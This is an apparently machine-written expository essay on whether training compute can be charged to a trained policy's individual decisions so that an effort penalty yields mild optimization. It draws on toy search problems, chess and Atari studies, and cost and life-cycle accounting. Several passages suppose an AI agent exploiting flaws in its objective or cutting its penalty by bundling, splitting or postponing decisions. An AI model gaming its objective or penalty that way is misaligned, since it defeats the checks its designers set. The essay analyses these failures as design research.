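# Charging Training Compute to the Individual Decisions of a Trained Policy

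## Why does a penalty on run-time effort miss what training has already done?

In machine learning, a policy is a system that maps each situation to an action. For example, a chess program takes a board position and returns a move, and a driving controller takes a camera image and returns a steering angle. Most policies of interest today are neural networks. Developers train them by adjusting the network's numerical parameters, over many examples or many rounds of trial and error, until its outputs score well. They then deploy the policy, usually with the parameters frozen. Each time the deployed policy produces an action counts as one decision.

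Computation goes into a decision at two different times. Run-time compute (r) is what the policy uses to produce that one action. Training compute (T) is what the developers used to produce the policy, before its first decision. A chess program that is given only the rules and searches through possible moves can have a large r and no T. For a large neural network, T is usually enormous compared with r.

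One proposal in AI safety aims for mild optimization by penalizing r. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the reference pages of the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. Capping the goal does not guarantee this. If the AI scores 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 still beats one that succeeds with probability 0.999, so the AI always has a reason to take another precaution, however outlandish. Mildness matters because designers make mistakes when they write goals down, and the harder an agent searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that exploits a mistake.

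An effort penalty subtracts λr from the task score an agent maximizes, where r is the amount of computation the agent uses and λ is the penalty per unit. At some point, further searching adds more to the penalty than to the score. A small gambling problem shows how this works, leaving aside agents that avoid the penalty by handing their thinking to another machine.

### The ticket machine

A machine prints tickets. Each ticket carries a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each costs c, and the player may buy as many as she likes before cashing in the best one. Say her best so far is b. Another ticket helps only if its number x exceeds b, and then it helps by x − b. Averaging over all the values x can take, the expected improvement is

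∫ from b to 1 of (x − b) dx = (1 − b)² / 2.

She should buy again while this is larger than c, and stop once c is at least (1 − b)²/2, which rearranges to

b ≥ 1 − √(2c).

She only needs to look one ticket ahead. Her best ticket so far never gets worse, and the better it is, the less she can expect another ticket to improve on it. So if the next ticket is not worth its price, no later one will be.

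With c = 0.02, the square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so she stops at the first ticket worth at least 0.8. One ticket in five is worth that much, so on average she buys five, spends 0.10 and cashes in a ticket worth 0.90. She settles for a good enough ticket because each one costs money and settling maximizes her winnings minus costs, even though her objective doesn't include settling.

The rule is a special case of the economist Martin Weitzman's result on Pandora's box problem, in which a searcher pays to open boxes with uncertain prizes. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the general solution. Each box has a reservation value σ that solves c = E[max(v − σ, 0)], where c is the cost of opening the box and v is the unknown prize. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of σ and stops when the best prize found so far exceeds the σ of every unopened box. For a uniform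 prize, the right-hand side is (1 − σ)²/2, which gives the ticket rule.

To connect this with safety, suppose the number on a ticket is an action's score on the objective the designers wrote, and the top 1% of tickets are misprints, meaning actions that score very well only because the objective has a flaw. The stopping rule then determines how often the player cashes in a misprint.

| Price per ticket | Stops at | Tickets bought, on average | Ticket cashed, on average | Chance that it is a misprint |
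|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 2.5% |
| 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 1.25% |

A higher price means less searching and fewer misprints, which is what the advocate of an effort penalty hopes for. (Whether effort tracks optimization pressure this neatly outside a toy problem is much less certain.)

In a variant of the standard problem, the tickets sit in numbered slots, and a display on the front of the machine changes before every game. The pattern on the display determines which slots hold the high numbers. A second player has practiced on 100,000 tickets and learned to read the display. She looks at it and buys one ticket, from a slot where she expects a number above 0.99.

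The trained player pays 0.02 at run time, a fifth of what the untrained player pays on average. The penalty therefore counts her as the more restrained of the two, even though she cashes in a misprint every time. Raising the price does not change her behavior either. At 0.32 a ticket, the untrained player accepts almost anything, while the trained player buys the same ticket as before and gives up only when the price exceeds what the ticket is worth. Weitzman's rule gives the same answer. A prize that she knows to be 0.99 has a reservation value of 0.99 − c, well above that of an unknown ticket at any of the prices in the table, so she buys that ticket first and has no reason to buy a second. At 0.02 a ticket, her practice would have cost 2,000, two thousand times the largest prize, but the run-time penalty does not count it.

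### Direct and amortized optimization

The two players correspond to two kinds of optimization that the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguished in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer works out its answer when the situation arises. The classic example is tree search in a board game, where the program explores possible moves and replies from the current position and picks the move that leads to the best outcomes, building a new tree for every move. An amortized optimizer uses a dataset of situations paired with good answers to learn a function that maps one to the other, and afterward it only has to evaluate that function. The word comes from statistics. In "amortized inference", as here, assembling the dataset and fitting the function takes a lot of work but each later use takes little, so with enough uses the average work per use becomes small.

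In symbols, with s for the situation, a for an action and U for the score, a direct optimizer computes

a(s) = the a that maximizes U(s, a)

anew for each s. An amortized optimizer picks parameters φ once,

φ* = the φ that minimizes E[L(a*, f_φ(s))],

where the average runs over pairs (s, a*) in the dataset and L measures how far the network's answer f_φ(s) falls from the good answer a*. At run time it computes f_φ*(s) and nothing else. (Millidge writes both for the parameters of a probability distribution, but the structure carries over to actions.) There is still plenty of maximizing in the second procedure. It went into finding each a* and into fitting φ, and all of it was over before anyone began to count r. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards instead of from worked answers, often has the same shape. Of a policy that learns this way without planning, Millidge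 writes that "All the optimization occurred during training".

Brandon Amos's *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* describes trained methods that solve problems many orders of magnitude faster than methods that start from scratch each time. Many strong systems combine both kinds of method. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searched a tree of moves at run time, but learned networks made the search far more efficient by giving it a good starting point and estimating the value of positions. An effort penalty on such a hybrid counts the computation used to search and run the networks, but not the computation used to train them. The developer can therefore easily reduce the penalty by training for longer.

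Amortized systems may be safer than direct optimizers, as Millidge leans toward thinking, but that does not by itself justify leaving training out of the account. With enough compute, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from anything it has done before, whereas an amortized one should mostly stay close to its training data. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the later version of the essay, sharpens the contrast by describing the case of infinite compute, where the direct optimizer finds the best answer there is and the amortized one arrives at the best estimate of what the answers in its dataset would look like. As Millidge recognizes, the safety argument assumes a dataset that gives little weight to unsafe outcomes. If the answers in the dataset are themselves the best results of a hard search, a policy that stays close to them reproduces what that search found, including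 the misprints.

### Chess without search

In one chess study, we can measure how much work moved from run time into training. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search a neural network could absorb. The team, at Google DeepMind, took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. They used Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. This required 15.3 billion estimates at 50 milliseconds each, or about 8,864 days (a little over 24 years) of engine time if run one after another. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. During play, the network rates each legal move and the program picks the highest-rated one, without exploring the replies.

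The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, and memory explains little of this because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. Against other programs on the same site, however, the network's rating was only 2299, while Stockfish with its 50 milliseconds per move reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the network's lower rating against programs: humans resign lost games where programs play on, ratings from the two pools of players do not compare well, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The system also still used a little search. When the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, the program ran Stockfish as a check and used it to choose among them, because the network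 tended to play indecisively in won positions. Training seems to have absorbed a large part of the engine's search, but not all of it.

r is not zero, because the network has to run once for each legal move, around thirty times per position, and Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractical in terms of speed. But it matters more for an effort penalty that r does not depend on T. A network with random parameters, which plays nonsense, needs exactly as much arithmetic per move as the same network after ten million training steps. When the team enlarged the training set from 10,000 games to 100,000 and then to a million, networks of the same size became more accurate on the puzzles, but their computation per move did not change, so a penalty on r would have been the same for all of them.

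Researchers have since brought r down as well. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a network of 191 million parameters that selects moves without tree search, trained to imitate the engine Leela Chess Zero. It needs one pass per position, where the 2024 network needed about thirty. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which takes that architecture as the strongest starting point of its kind, explains that the network learns to match how often the engine's search visited each move, so its training targets are records of searching.

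### What agents do when computation costs them something

None of the chess networks trained under a penalty, but the agents in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, Reinforcement Learning Conference, August 2026) did. They learned to play Atari video games, which run at 60 frames a second. Whenever an agent chose an action, it also chose whether to hold it for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. Each choice subtracted a penalty c from the game reward, and holding the action subtracted nothing more. The team set c separately for each game, at roughly the reward that an ordinary trained agent earned per decision, so the penalty was substantial.

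DQN, a standard learning agent, decides every five frames, or 12 times a second. Agents penalized for each decision averaged 3.6 decisions a second and scored higher than DQN in 75% of 46 games, although the penalty was not meant to raise scores. Orenstein and colleagues point to earlier findings that holding an action can make it easier to learn which actions led to reward, or can help exploration. Deciding less often does not alone explain the higher scores, because the penalized agents still did better in 61% of games when DQN was limited to four decisions a second.

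Penalizing each decision led the agents to make fewer of them, and they made fewer still as the penalty, c, rose from a tenth of its normal value to ten times it. But the penalty could not reduce training, because the design fixed it at 40 million decisions for both kinds of agent. Holding actions for longer only spread those decisions over more play. In the game Pong, the penalized agent trained on 710 million frames and DQN on 200 million.

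Pong is also the game whose results most resemble the ticket machine. Early in training, the agent improved a great deal without deciding much less often. Its decision rate fell only once it played well. By then it had learned when decisions matter, and it made more of them just before the ball reached its paddle and fewer while the ball traveled away. Its score hardly changed across the whole range of penalties. In Breakout and Asterix, a high penalty did lower the score, so playing well does not always take so few decisions. The penalty made the Pong agent decide less often, and the agent kept winning because training had taught it how to win with few decisions.

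This evidence is only suggestive. Orenstein and colleagues were aiming for efficiency, did not test for mildness, and used games with no planted flaws for an agent to exploit. During training, each decision also included storing experience and learning from it, so c partly penalized training as it happened. But a deployed copy of the Pong agent would be penalized only for the few decisions it makes, not for the 40 million training decisions that taught it to make so few.

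The obvious fix is to charge each decision λ(r + a), where a is some share of T. Setting a to zero gives back the run-time penalty, while setting it to T charges every decision for all of training, even though the training was done only once. Most possible values of a lie between these extremes. If the 2024 chess network had played only one game of forty moves, an equal split would charge each move for about 222 days of Stockfish's time. Over a billion moves, the same split would come to less than a second per move. The network, position and move could be identical in both cases, which leaves open how much of the training a decision should be charged for.

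## What must a charge for training do to work as a penalty?

The ticket machine comes from *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum post on effort penalties. The post ends with a list of open questions, including how training compute fits in. To answer that question, we need a model with both kinds of compute.

A developer spends T units of compute to train a policy, which then makes n decisions. Decision i has value v_i, uses r_i units of run-time compute and carries a charge c_i, its share of T. (The letter c no longer stands for the price of a ticket.) The agent acts so as to maximize

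the sum, over all decisions i from 1 to n, of v_i − λ(r_i + c_i).

Anyone with access to the machines can measure r_i and T, but c_i has to be set by an accounting rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that training improves the policy for all future queries at once, so no measurement can show how much of T belongs to any single decision.

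Two results follow from this model in a line or two of algebra. Neither comes from a published source, although both are closely related to ideas in accounting and reinforcement learning.

### A charge that is equal for every action

Suppose the policy has to choose between two actions, and the charge is c either way. The first action is better if

v(first) − λ(r(first) + c) > v(second) − λ(r(second) + c).

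The term λc appears on both sides and cancels, so the better action is the same for any c. The charge can affect only whether the agent uses the policy, since an agent that leaves it switched off is not charged.

Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8, and the free option of not using the policy is worth 0. This example omits run-time compute and sets λ to 1.

| Option | No charge | Charge of 3 | Charge of 11 |
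|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 10 | 7 | −1 |
| Second action | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Not using the policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent can use its policy to take an action worth 10 or one worth 8, and the same charge applies to both. At a charge of 3 the agent still takes the first action, and at 11 it stops using the policy. If the first action is an extreme plan that exploits a mistake in the objective, and the second is the sensible plan, no flat charge can get the agent to choose the sensible plan. That would require charging over 2 more for the first action than for the second.

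Both problems have occurred at universities. *Summary of Service Department Cost Allocation Methods and Dysfunctional Incentives* (Bonner, 2023) describes a university that takes a flat monthly telephone fee out of each professor's research allowance. The professors dislike the fee, but it doesn't change what they do because they can't avoid it. Another university charges departments about $50 to use classroom computer equipment for anything other than teaching, when the true extra cost is some wear on a projector bulb. Many departments leave the equipment idle, and their professors go back to transparencies. Both cases illustrate the accounting rule in the textbook chapter *Differential Decision Making* that a cost is relevant to a decision only if it differs between the alternatives.

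A charge is equal for every action only if the later charges that follow each action are equal too. *Reward Centering* (2024) warns that subtracting the average reward from every reward can change a problem that has an end. In its example, an agent on a grid receives −1 on every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the fastest route. Adding 1 to every reward makes all routes score zero, and the agent then has no reason to reach the goal quickly. The Atari agents of Orenstein and colleagues likewise responded to a flat penalty because holding an action for longer postponed the next charge.

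The result also assumes that the agent takes the best action. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every action's value leaves behavior unchanged only if the selection rule ignores such constants, as picking the highest value does. An agent that chose between actions worth 10 and 8 with probability proportional to their value would take the first 56% of the time. A flat charge of 3 would raise that to 58%, making the agent slightly less mild.

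### Charges that always add up to T

Now let the charges differ between actions as much as anyone likes, but require them to sum to T whatever the deployed agent does. Over its lifetime the agent receives

the sum of (v_i − λr_i), minus λT.

Training appears only in the last term, which is a constant, so an agent that counts its lifetime total behaves exactly as it would without any charge for training. This is true however T is divided among its decisions. Even if an extreme action carries ten times the charge of a mild one, an agent that takes the mild one has the difference added to the charges for its other decisions, so its total charge for training stays the same. Economists call this kind of charge a lump-sum tax.

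A similar case arises in carbon accounting. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (Wiesner, Lannelongue and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for cloud customers to divide the emissions their provider reports among their own workloads, so that the shares add up to the reported total. In the simplest version, each workload's share is proportional to its estimated emissions. Suppose the provider reports 100 kg and two workloads have equal estimates, so each receives 50 kg. If the first halves its emissions and the report stays the same, its share falls to 33 kg and the other's rises to 67 kg. The first workload's share falls only because the second takes on the difference. If a single workload made up the whole report, it would still receive all 100 kg after halving its emissions, a limit that Wiesner and colleagues derive themselves. The lifetime-counting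 agent is like the lone workload, because any charge that one of its decisions avoids falls on its other decisions.

The result depends on how the agent weighs present and future charges. If it maximizes each decision separately, only the present c_i matters to it, and unequal charges can steer it. If it discounts the future, it gains by postponing charges. At a discount of 10% per decision, a charge of 100 that falls ten decisions later weighs only about 35 now. This gives the agent a reason to postpone decisions with large charges, which is different from making milder decisions. If the agent never uses the policy, there are no decisions to carry T, so the choice of whether to use it remains open, as it did under a flat charge.

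A 1999 reinforcement learning theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell addresses much of this question. It describes what designers can add to an agent's rewards without changing which policies are best. The method, called potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over an endless path, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes, this preserves the whole ranking of policies, including which ones are best. A flat charge of λc on every decision, forever, is the special case in which Φ equals λc/(1 − γ) in every state.

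Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove a converse that is more useful here. They assume that the agent's actions can determine which of the possible next states it reaches. An added reward then leaves the best policies unchanged for every task only if its discounted total is the same along all endless paths from the same starting state. If the total charge differs between two paths, there is some task on which the charge changes what the agent should do. (It need not be the task the designers care about.)

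A charge for training can affect behavior if it differs between the actions open to an agent that decides one step at a time, or if the agent can change its total charge. The remaining possibility is a limit. Suppose the designers replace the penalty with a ban on any decision whose run-time compute plus training charge (r + c) exceeds 12. Let the action worth 10 need 5 units of run-time compute and the action worth 8 need 1. At a charge of 3, both are allowed, and the agent takes the first. At a charge of 11, the first totals 16 and is forbidden, so the agent takes the second, which totals 12. The limit thus makes the agent choose the milder action at the same flat charge that made it give up the policy under a penalty.

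### Why completeness pulls against incentive

Charges are complete if they add up to the training compute used. The following running example shows why completeness causes trouble. Training takes T = 1,000,000 units of compute, and the policy makes 1,000 decisions. Of these, 900 are easy, and a policy trained with 100,000 units could have made them just as well. The other 100 are hard and need the full run. The fully trained policy makes the easy decisions too, so the developer trains only once. Run-time compute r is the same for every decision, so a penalty on r alone would be the same for easy and hard decisions.

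The least training that a given set of decisions would have needed is then

- 0 if the set is empty,
- 100,000 if it contains only easy decisions,
- 1,000,000 if it contains at least one hard decision.

Suppose the deployed agent declines all 100 hard decisions and makes only the 900 easy ones. In hindsight, a tenth of the training would have been enough. But the developer has already used the full million units of computation, and a complete scheme must charge all of them to the easy decisions. The agent's lifetime charge for training is therefore the same as before, even though it attempts much less. To reward it for holding back, the designers would have to lower the total charge, perhaps to 100,000, but the scheme would then be incomplete because 900,000 units of real computation would be charged to no decision.

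A similar conflict arises in the economic theory of teams. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that controlling incentives requires schemes that do not balance the budget, and Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. Several people produce revenue together. Nobody can observe how hard each one works, so pay can depend only on total revenue, and all of it goes to the team. For each member to work the right amount, their own pay has to rise by a dollar whenever they bring in another dollar. But if the shares must sum to the revenue, an extra dollar of revenue can raise the members' combined pay by only one dollar. Two people who split everything equally each keep fifty cents of the extra dollar they earn, so they stop working too soon. This argument assumes pay varies smoothly with revenue, but Border also gives a longer one that covers rules with jumps.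 The solution is to discard some of the revenue. Each member gets a fixed sum if revenue reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short, and the fixed sums add up to less than the revenue.

This is only an analogy, since a team has several people with hidden efforts and the model above has a single agent. The single agent's case is worse in one way, because exact sharing completely removes the lifetime-counting agent's incentive to reduce training charges, whereas it only weakens a team member's incentive. Other work on dividing costs finds the same tension. *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs* considers schemes for choosing who gets a service and dividing its cost, based on what people say the service is worth to them, in which no one gains by lying. No such scheme can both cover the cost exactly and always serve the best set of people. *Efficient Cost Allocation* proposes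 a rule for dividing the cost of shared resources among a firm's divisions, which achieves efficiency by letting the charges only approximately match the cost. Designers of an effort penalty could make the same compromise, or apply the penalty when someone chooses how much to train, while T can still change.

### Five tests for a charge

*Completeness* is still worth testing for, because without it a method could charge every decision zero, or charge every decision all of T. In an example from Wiesner and colleagues, a language-model server has reported emissions of 100 kg over three days. A measure based only on the energy the work draws above idle accounts for 58 kg, and the industry's standard measure, which adds a share of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware, accounts for 63 kg. But completeness does little to determine how the charge should be divided, since an equal split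 satisfies it and so does charging everything to decision 1. *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (2026), which divides energy among language-model requests that a machine processes together, treats completeness as necessary but notes that it does not settle how to distribute the energy.

The next test is *sensitivity to the action chosen*, which matters because of the first result. Real allocation schemes often fail something like it. Wiesner and colleagues compared eleven cloud providers that give customers carbon reports for general computing, and checked whether a customer who rents the same machine for the same time but uses it less intensively would see lower emissions. Six providers' reports would not show lower emissions, four providers did not document this, and only Scaleway's method responded, though only in part. But a charge that was higher for mild actions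 than for extreme ones would pass this test and still do harm.

The agent also has to *know the charge when it decides*. If the charge depends on total use, nobody can know it at the first decision, because nobody knows how many more decisions will follow. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting framework for companies, requires the number of tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) that a model will process over its lifetime. No frontier developer discloses this number. In the framework's illustrative case, training accounts for 32% to 56% of a company's AI emissions, depending on the number assumed. Disclosure would only partly help, because the developer's own figure is a forecast until the model retires. An agent can respond to a forecast, but somebody then has to decide who bears the difference when the forecast is wrong. The cloud carbon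 shares have a milder version of the problem, since they are provisional until the provider publishes its report, typically 14 to 21 days after the month ends.

*Resistance to dilution and bundling* concerns what counts as a decision. Dilution lowers the charge per decision by adding trivial ones. Under an equal split, an agent that adds 9,000 trivial decisions to the 1,000 in the running example cuts the charge on each to a tenth. Its lifetime total is still T, but the lower charge can bring a hard decision under a per-decision limit. Bundling lowers the total by combining several decisions into one when each decision carries a fixed charge. An agent that submits forty moves as a single plan is then charged once instead of forty times, even if it did the same thinking.

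*How to Price Shared Optimizations in the Cloud* (2012) describes a pricing rule under which a user can pay less by registering twice. In its example, an improvement to a shared service costs 101. Alice values it highly, and 99 other users value it at 1 each. Split equally among 100 people, the cost would be 1.01 each, so the others drop out and Alice has to pay the full 101. If she registers twice, there are 101 apparent users, the price falls to 1, everyone joins, and she pays 2. The rule prevents users from gaining by lying about how much they value the service or when they want it, but it doesn't prevent them from gaining by registering twice. The other users don't lose by this, and the paper regards the outcome as acceptable, but a safety penalty would be useless if an agent could cut it from 101 to 2 by renaming things.

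*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) compares rules for dividing credit among suppliers of data. Equal shares per registered identity can fail when one supplier poses as several. Shares based on the number of items are unaffected by such a split if the total number of items stays the same, but they fail when someone submits copies. This suggests that charging for decisions by the amount of work would stop an agent from gaining merely by splitting or merging them, though it could still pad them with pointless work.

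The last test is *computability*. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the energy of a batch of language-model requests among them. This value averages the energy each request adds over all orders in which the requests could join. For one batch of 8 requests, an exact answer took 255 measured runs, one for every possible group of requests. With 1,000 decisions, the number of groups has 302 digits. Measuring how much training a group of decisions needs could also mean training another policy, whereas a run on a batch of requests is quick to repeat. The running example avoids these problems because only three amounts of training are possible, and it is easy to see which one applies to a group. For a real policy, nobody has a list of the least training each decision needs.

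## What do life-cycle and cost accounting count, and how do they divide it?

In the running example, training takes exactly 1,000,000 units of compute, and the only difficulty is dividing them. Real developers also have to decide what to count. Environmental accountants have worked on both problems for decades, mostly with physical products, and cost accountants have worked on how to divide costs for longer.

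### The servers behind BLOOM

Life-cycle assessment (LCA) estimates a product's effects on the environment, from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. Estimates for AI use LCA results for computer servers. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, estimated how much of the carbon from manufacturing BLOOM's 48 training servers to attribute to the model. They put a server without its graphics processors (GPUs) at about 2,500 kg of CO2 equivalent and each of its eight GPUs at 150 kg, for a total of about 3,700 kg.

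Every LCA needs a system boundary, the rule for which activities count. Luccioni and colleagues counted the servers and GPUs but not the network switches or cooling equipment, because they had no data on how these were distributed and used. An LCA also needs a functional unit, the unit of service over which to divide the total, which here is an hour of use. The computing center keeps its machines for six years and uses them 85% of the time, or about 44,700 hours. BLOOM's final training took 1.08 million GPU-hours, so its share of the manufacturing emissions is 11.2 tonnes. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, started from the same 3,700 kg for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI. They assumed a four-year life and made no allowance for idle time, so they assigned about a quarter more emissions to each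 GPU-hour.

A server's footprint is easy to divide by hours when the server does one job at a time. Suppose instead that a hospital and a bank rent the same server at once. ISO (2020), the international standards body, calls splitting the footprint between them "allocation" in an amendment to ISO 14044, its LCA standard. *Reviewing ISO compliant multifunctionality practices in environmental life cycle modeling* (Moretti, Corona and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard's order of preference, which would apply to the server as follows.

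1. Avoid dividing. If only the hospital uses one of the disks, that disk goes to the hospital. Alternatively, the analyst can study both services together, which LCA practitioners call system expansion.
2. Divide by physical cause, meaning the way inputs change when the amount of each service changes. If the bank doubles its workload and the server draws 30 more watts, those watts belong to the bank.
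3. Divide by some other relationship, such as economic value. The bank might pay two thirds of the rent and take two thirds of what remains.

Making the server's metal case takes the same materials however much work each customer sends, so the second step cannot divide those materials between them. The same problem arises in joint production, as when a farmer raising sheep for meat also gets wool. *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044* explains that when the amounts of two products cannot vary independently, no physical relationship can serve as the basis for dividing. Training is close to joint production, though a developer can shift the mix of a policy's skills somewhat by changing its training data.

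That leaves economic value. *Market information in life cycle assessment* traces division by revenue to cost accounting, and notes that analysts have largely given up simpler physical measures, such as the weight of each product, for lack of a justification. In an effort penalty, division by value has a curious effect. Suppose the penalty for training takes a fixed fraction k of each decision's value v. The agent then maximizes

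v − kv − λr = (1 − k) × (v − λr / (1 − k)).

For any k below 1, this is the same as the run-time penalty with a larger coefficient on r. At k = 0.5 the coefficient doubles, which would restrain only the untrained player at the ticket machine.

### Sharing out a total and estimating a change

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of life-cycle assessment (LCA). An attributional study estimates the impacts that belong to a product, while a consequential study predicts the effects of introducing it.

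The two can give very different numbers for one model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the training of Olmo 3, a later family from the Allen Institute for AI, stage by stage. The larger base model, with 32 billion parameters, took 1,120,912 GPU-hours. The developers then made two variants from it, Think and Instruct. Think, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, took 96,561 more GPU-hours, and Instruct, which answers directly, took 7,128.

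An attributional accountant who splits the base's hours equally would assign 567,584 hours to Instruct and 657,017 to Think, which sum to the actual total. A consequential accountant would count the hours added by the decision to make each variant. If the developers were going to make Think anyway, making Instruct as well added 7,128 hours, about one eightieth of its attributional share. If they were going to make Instruct anyway, making Think as well added 96,561. Together, these additions account for only 8% of the total because neither includes the base's hours.

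A full consequential study would also include indirect effects. *OLMo*, the 2024 report on the first models in the family, says that releasing a base model lets other developers build on it instead of repeating the work. If enough of them do, the release could reduce the total amount of training. But any estimate of that reduction depends on what those developers would have done without the release. Ekvall (1999) warned in *System Expansion and Allocation in Life Cycle Assessment* that models of indirect effects often rest on inaccurate assumptions.

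This is the conflict between completeness and incentive again. Attributional charges add up to T but need not change when the agent does something different, while consequential charges follow the agent's choices and leave much of T with nobody. (By the time a deployed policy makes a decision, none of its training is still avoidable, so a strict consequential accountant would charge it nothing.)

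### Embodied energy and emergy

The equal split above needed only one step back, from variant to base. Longer chains are common because a model can be trained on data that another model generated, and that model had its own training. Energy analysts faced the same difficulty in the 1970s, because making steel takes coal, mining coal takes machines, and making machines takes steel.

Clark Bullard and Robert Herendeen solved it in *The Energy Cost of Goods and Services* (1975) by requiring every industry to balance. The energy embodied in what an industry sells equals the energy embodied in what it buys, plus any energy it takes directly from the earth. Suppose a mine extracts 100 GJ of coal a year and wears out one machine doing it, and a factory makes five machines a year from 40 GJ of coal. Let x be the energy embodied in each GJ of coal and y the energy embodied in each machine. Then

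100x = 100 + y for the mine,

5y = 40x for the factory.

The solution is x = 1.087 and y = 8.70. Outside buyers receive the remaining 60 GJ of coal and four machines, which embody 65.2 and 34.8 GJ respectively. These add up to the 100 GJ that the mine took out of the ground, so the charges are complete despite the loop.

The same balance would work for models that learn from one another. If a teacher model took 1,000 units of compute to train and a tenth of everything it ever writes goes to a student, the student is charged 100 units, plus the compute used to generate that text. The method assumes that every unit of an industry's output carries the same amount of energy. For a policy, it would give easy and hard decisions equal shares of the training compute.

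The ecologist Howard Odum let the amounts assigned to some products add up to more than the total that went into them. He measured emergy, which is all the energy used directly or indirectly to make something, converted to one common form, usually sunlight. When a flow splits into branches of the same kind, like a river into channels, each branch is assigned its share. But wool and meat are each assigned all the emergy that went into the sheep, because producing either one takes a whole sheep. If two such co-products later meet in one process, the analyst counts only the larger amount, to avoid counting the sheep twice.

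An accountant who treated decisions as co-products in this sense would charge each of them for the whole of training. In the running example, the charges would total a billion units, a thousand times what the developer used. This total is consistent with emergy accounting, because emergy measures how much had to happen before a thing could exist, which is T for every decision of a trained policy. As a penalty, however, the charge cannot make an agent prefer the milder of two actions, because it is the same for both. Odum's rule for co-products that recombine would also charge a plan of forty moves no more than a single move, so an agent could reduce its total charge by bundling moves into one plan.

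### Can one division be the right one?

The accountant Arthur Thomas argued that no fact determines how a cost should be divided. In *The Allocation Problem in Financial Accounting Theory* (1969), he called most of his profession's allocations "incorrigible", meaning that no observation could confirm or refute them.

Here are three ways of dividing the million units in the running example among its 900 easy decisions and 100 hard ones.

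| Rule | Each easy decision | Each hard decision |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Easy decisions pay for the training they needed, hard ones pay the rest | 111 | 9,000 |
| Hard decisions pay for everything | 0 | 10,000 |

All three rules account for every unit. The developer's logs, electricity bills and finished network would be the same under each rule, so inspecting them could not show that one rule is correct.

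One reply is that observations can rule out some divisions once people agree on a principle. A common principle is that no group should be charged more than it would cost to serve that group alone. Equal shares violate it because they charge the easy decisions 900,000 for training that would have cost 100,000 on its own. The other two rules satisfy it, as does any rule that charges the easy decisions a total of between 0 and 100,000. Thomas could answer that the principle is not an observation. Applying it also requires knowing what a training run that nobody carried out would have cost. Other theorists add principles until only one division satisfies them all. The Shapley value is derived this way, but a different set of principles selects a different division.

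In *The Costs and Benefits of Cost Allocations* (1979), Jerold Zimmerman looked for benefits that might explain why firms keep allocating costs. He suggested that an allocated overhead can work as a lump-sum tax, which leaves a manager with less to spend on perks. He also suggested that it can stand in for real costs that are hard to see, such as the delays one department causes others when it ties up a shared telephone line.

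The first benefit does not carry over to the effort penalty, since a lump-sum tax does not change what the agent does. The second might, because designers cannot directly measure how much optimization lies behind an action, and a charge for training could be a usable stand-in. They would then judge the charge by how the agent behaves under it, which they can observe. Thomas's argument therefore counts less against a penalty than against a financial report, where readers take the figure as a fact about the firm. Thomas later described "sterilized" allocations, which lead to the same decision as no allocation at all. An allocation of that kind would fail as an effort penalty, which is meant to change the agent's decisions.

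### What counts as training?

All these methods divide a total, and for AI models that total varies widely depending on what is counted. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Amazon, compares three projects by the share of their emissions that came from the final training run, the one that produces the released model. It gives 37% for BLOOM, about 50% for OLMo and 4% for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. The original papers support the Moshi figure, contradict the OLMo figure and leave a question about the BLOOM figure.

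| Project | Final run, per Bashir and colleagues | Final run, from the project's own figures |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 37% | 37% as published, though the tonnages give 41% |
| OLMo | about 50% | 66% of emissions from electricity, 59% of GPU-hours |
| Moshi | 4% | under 4% of GPU-hours |
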